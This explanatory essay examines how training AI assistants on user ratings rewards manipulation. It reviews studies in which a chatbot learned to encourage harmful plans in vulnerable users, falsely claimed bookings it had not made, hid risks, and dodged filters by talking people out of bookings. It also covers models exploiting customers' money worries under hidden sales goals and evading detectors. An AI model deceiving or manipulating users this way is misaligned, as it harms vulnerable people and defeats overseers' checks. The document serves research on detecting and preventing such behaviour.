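| What the assistant does | "This supplement works" | "My doctor does not listen to me" | Chance of a sale | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Praises the supplement | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Criticises her doctor | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

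The two tactics would be equally good for sales without the penalty. The penalty cancels the assistant's gain from praising the supplement, so training favours turning Hanna against her doctor. Distrusting her doctor could do her more harm than an exaggerated hope about magnesium.

The shop could add the doctor to its list, but the assistant might then find a third belief to influence. A better precaution is to measure some beliefs that never affect the reward. Training can't teach the assistant to get round questions that don't affect its score, so a rise in one of those beliefs would be a useful warning. This stops working if the company keeps retraining until the answers to the extra questions look good, because it is then selecting for those answers too.

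### Why a shorter horizon helps only sometimes

Criticising Hanna's doctor increases the assistant's reward only if she buys something later. If training counted only her reaction to the current reply, it would not reward the assistant for a sale next week. Carroll and colleagues (2024) analyse how the horizon, the number of steps over which training adds up reward, affects the incentive to influence people.

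A short horizon rules out some influence because there isn't time for it. If changing someone's mind takes five steps, a system that trains on three can't learn to do it. A short horizon can also remove the incentive to influence someone, because the early steps lose more reward than the system has time to regain. Turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, for example, produced a net gain only from the third step.

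But a short horizon can also leave out the later costs of influence, as it does with clickbait. Shortening the horizon to prevent addiction could therefore bring back clickbait, and lengthening it to prevent clickbait could encourage addiction.

An example in the paper's appendix shows how hard it is to find a safe length. Leaving a person alone earns 1 at every step. Influencing them earns −10 at each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on.

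| Steps counted | Total for leaving them alone | Total for influencing them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | −20 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 24 |
| 15 | 15 | 19 |
| 16 | 16 | 15 |

The system has an incentive to influence the user only when its horizon is 6 to 15 steps long. A designer who tested horizons of 5 and 20 steps would find no incentive and might wrongly assume that a horizon of 10 was safe.

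For chat assistants, the obvious one-step influence is flattery. Carroll and colleagues point out that a model can infer what a user wants to hear and adapt to it within a single reply. *Position* (2026), which calls for models that serve users' well-being, similarly criticises training on ratings from single sessions.

A longer horizon might not discourage flattery either. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) reports that in simulated conversations, rewarding nothing but the user's agreement achieved most of the available gain in predicted retention. If flattery pleases people now and also brings them back, it pays at both lengths. (The retention figures are a model's predictions, so real users might tire of it.)

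Short horizons can also reduce quality. In the five-turn simulated conversations in *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives* (2025), optimising each reply separately could make the whole conversation worse. Checking replies one at a time can similarly miss where a conversation may lead. *Broaden your SCOPE! Efficient Multi-turn Conversation Planning for LLMs with Semantic Space* (2025) gives an example of two replies that both look harmless to a safety classifier. Simulating the rest of the conversation shows that one of them could lead from vaping to drugs.

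One compromise is to train the system over a short horizon but have an overseer who thinks further ahead approve or reject each action. *MONA* (2025) proposes this to prevent multi-step schemes. It removes the incentive for them but doesn't guarantee that they never occur. If the first part of a scheme happens to earn high reward by itself, the system may carry it out by accident and then need only a few more steps to benefit from the scheme.

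### When short-horizon training isn't short

A company may also underestimate how far ahead its system optimizes, because the system chooses only one reply at a time. Suppose it chooses each reply by predicting whether the user will come back next week. The company then records who came back, retrains the predictor on those records and deploys the system again. After each round, the predictor better estimates how a reply affects the user's chance of returning, given everything the system will do afterwards, and the system picks replies that raise that chance.

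Carroll and colleagues show that under fairly mild assumptions this loop arrives at the same policy as long-run reinforcement learning. YouTube's 2016 system worked this way, choosing videos one at a time by how long they would keep a person watching in that session. The system's real horizon is roughly that of the longest-term result the company predicts. The argument requires accurate predictions, and it may hold only loosely on a platform where users and content keep changing. A chat company that wants a short horizon has to check what its reward signal predicts as well as how many replies it scores at once. Meta, for example, chose hearts partly because they correlate with users returning.

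### Learning to target 2% of users

Even a short horizon can allow serious harm. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that already had ordinary safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings over only one or two steps. Other language models played the users and rated the chatbot's replies. Each round of training made highly rated replies more likely, and the next round used conversations with the updated chatbot.

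Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In therapy-style chats, the chatbot learned to encourage users who wanted support for things like drug use or violence. In another setting, its booking tool always failed, but users couldn't see the failure, and the chatbot learned to tell them it had made the booking. When people asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, it learned to leave out the risks.

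Williams and colleagues had designed these users to reward bad replies, which most real people might not do. So they repeated the therapy experiment with a mix of users, in which only those whose backgrounds suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot rewarded encouragement. Even when these users made up just 2% of the population, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else suitable advice. It did so even when their backgrounds didn't include gullibility.

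The researchers also tried horizons of up to ten steps and saw no significant increase in harm. They attribute this to unstable training, so we can't tell from the experiment whether longer horizons are safer or more dangerous.

The first of the two remedies they tested was to mix standard safety examples into every round of training. In the therapy chats this did little to reduce the harm, even when safety examples made up 75% of the training data. But it improved the chatbot's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, which could convince a company that it had solved the problem.

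The second was to have another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, though no version of the filter worked best everywhere. With the booking tool, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot learned instead to talk people out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The shop's assistant similarly switched from praising magnesium to criticising Hanna's doctor once the first tactic was blocked.

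### How averages hide harm to a few

Suppose a chatbot gives harmful replies to 90% of the 2% of its users who are vulnerable, and to nobody else. Its overall rate of harmful replies is 1.8%. Such a small group would barely affect a shift penalty based on the average change in belief. The public tests also failed to detect the targeting by Williams and colleagues' chatbot, which scored the same on them as before training.

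Small trials can miss vulnerable users. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a random sample of 100 people has about a 13% chance (0.98^100) of including none of them. A sample of 1,000 would include about 20, but anyone who looks only at the average will miss them. Designers could report the share of users whose beliefs move by more than 30 points and compare it with the share in a control group, since careless answers can also look like large changes in belief. They could also recruit more people from groups they suspect are vulnerable and report each group's results separately.

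Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, made such a comparison for customer-service assistants. They gave 15 models hidden sales goals in 540 everyday scenarios. In one, an airline customer who is very short of money asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. Without a sales goal, the assistant recommended the refund all 20 times. When instructed to promote the voucher, it cited the customer's tight finances as a reason to take it.

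To measure targeting, Jiang and colleagues wrote the customers' messages in pairs that differed by one sentence. For example, one message might say that money was extremely tight and the other that it was not an issue. They counted how often a reply used that sentence to push the sale. Suppose a sales goal raises this rate from 2% to 20% for customers who are short of money, and from 2% to 8% for the others. The targeting effect would then be 18 − 6 = 12 percentage points. Across nine open models, the actual effect was 10.4 points for money worries and 6.7 for distress.

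Of the 15 models, 14 pushed the hidden goal, and 12 exploited distress or money worries to do so. The exception, GPT-6.1-sol, pushed the goal in at most 2.1% of replies. GPT-5.4-mini pushed it more often than that, but less often with users who had money worries than with users who didn't. Models clearly don't have to target vulnerable people, even when their instructions give them a reason to.

These models were following a company's instructions, whereas the chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues had learned targeting from ratings, so the study by Jiang and colleagues isn't a replication. It also used single artificial messages and didn't measure whether customers gave in. OpenAI's withdrawn update of April 2025 is evidence that ratings can cause trouble with real users, although that model flattered people in general rather than a small group.

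The newer study helps explain why filtering by model judges had mixed results. Without special training, the best judges recognised exploitative sales pitches only about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Trained detectors reached 79% from the reply alone and 83% with the customer's message as well. But on the open models' replies, a trained detector missed 15% to 29% of the exploitative pitches to vulnerable customers and 8% to 16% of those to other customers, so a filter would work least well for the people who need it most. Pitches to vulnerable customers may be harder to detect because sympathy and pressure use much the same words.

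*LLM Hypnosis* (2025) reports that a small amount of malicious feedback from a few ordinary users is enough to make a model spread false information to all its users. A company that trains on ratings therefore has to watch for unusual groups among the people who give the ratings as well as among the people who could be harmed.

### Holding the assistant to the norms of its role

Hanna's sister could read a transcript and object to an assistant that turned Hanna against her doctor, without knowing whether Hanna believed any of it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest a standard of this kind. They would align an AI system with the norms of its role, which for a general assistant means the ideal of a good assistant. They list several things such an assistant does:

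- It admits that it is unsure what the person wants, and doesn't assume that a preference in one situation carries over to another.
- When a choice is hard, it helps the person make an informed decision and doesn't pretend to know which option is best.
- It lets people's values change through exploration, reflection, choice or even drift, but doesn't manipulate them.
- It respects other people, so it might try to dissuade someone from acting in anger and might refuse to help them harm someone.

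This approach works in the cases where a shift penalty had trouble. A tutor's role is to change what pupils believe, so its norms can permit large changes in belief as long as it teaches honestly. A general norm against turning people away from other sources of help would also protect Hanna's trust in her doctor, even if nobody had listed that belief. In one reply that Jiang and colleagues collected, an assistant talked a customer out of a second opinion before spinal surgery. A reviewer could reject that reply without any model of the customer.

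Akbulut and colleagues give a further reason to judge conduct separately from results. They distinguish the harm of interfering with someone's reasoning from the harm of whatever the person then believes or does. An attempt at manipulation is wrong because it interferes with the person's reasoning, even if it fails.

Training for role norms wouldn't require a new method. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that companies already ask paid raters whether replies are helpful, harmless and truthful, which means the raters judge replies against a standard rather than report what they personally want. Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters have another advantage over users. The model usually knows nothing about the individual rater, so it can learn tricks that work on raters in general but can't target one person's weaknesses.

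The difficulty is deciding what the norms require. An assistant that mustn't manipulate people's values needs some account of which influences count as manipulation, and this reopens much of the argument over which changes are legitimate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think society has to settle the norms collectively. That may be easier than agreeing on what Hanna should value, because people with different values can still agree that a shop assistant shouldn't exploit a customer's distress.

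### Can honest, relevant answers still mislead?

Suppose ten trials have tested magnesium tablets for tiredness, and three found a benefit. A trial finds a benefit 60% of the time if the tablets work and 20% of the time if they don't, so each success triples the odds that they work and each failure halves them. Hanna initially thinks there is a 30% chance that they work. She asks the assistant three times for a trial in which magnesium helped, and each time it accurately describes a different real one.

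If she treats the three as typical, her odds rise by a factor of 27 and her confidence reaches 92%. All ten trials together would have multiplied her odds by 27/128 and left her confidence at about 8%. The assistant told no lies and answered exactly what she asked. In the simulations of delusional spiraling, a chatbot misled people by selecting which truths to report, but here Hanna selected them through her own questions, perhaps without noticing.

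A reviewer who checked each reply for honesty and relevance would approve all three. The norm has to cover the whole conversation to catch the problem, for example by requiring that Hanna learn what the evidence as a whole suggests. The reviewer then needs to know about the seven other trials and roughly what Hanna would conclude without them. That brings back a small part of the user model, but roughly estimating what a typical reader would conclude is much easier than forecasting Hanna's beliefs.

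The experiments by Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a ban on deception has uneven effects. In one version, Gemini had a hidden goal and instructions not to deceive anyone or invent information. It still changed people's beliefs about public policy and investments more than the cards did. On policy, it was not significantly less persuasive than the version instructed to manipulate, although it used manipulative tactics in 8.8% of replies rather than 30.3%. On supplements, however, it was less likely than the cards to strengthen a preference people already had.

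The hidden goal arguably breaks a norm in itself, since people usually want to know when an adviser is trying to sell them something. A reviewer may be unable to detect the goal from the conversation. Jiang and colleagues had some assistants pursue their sales goal while appearing to give only plain facts. A detector trained on open sales talk did no better than chance at distinguishing these pitches from ones made by models without such a goal. Training on other ways of hiding a goal improved its performance considerably, but Jiang and colleagues also suggest that platforms could take the simpler step of making companies register the commercial goals they give their assistants.
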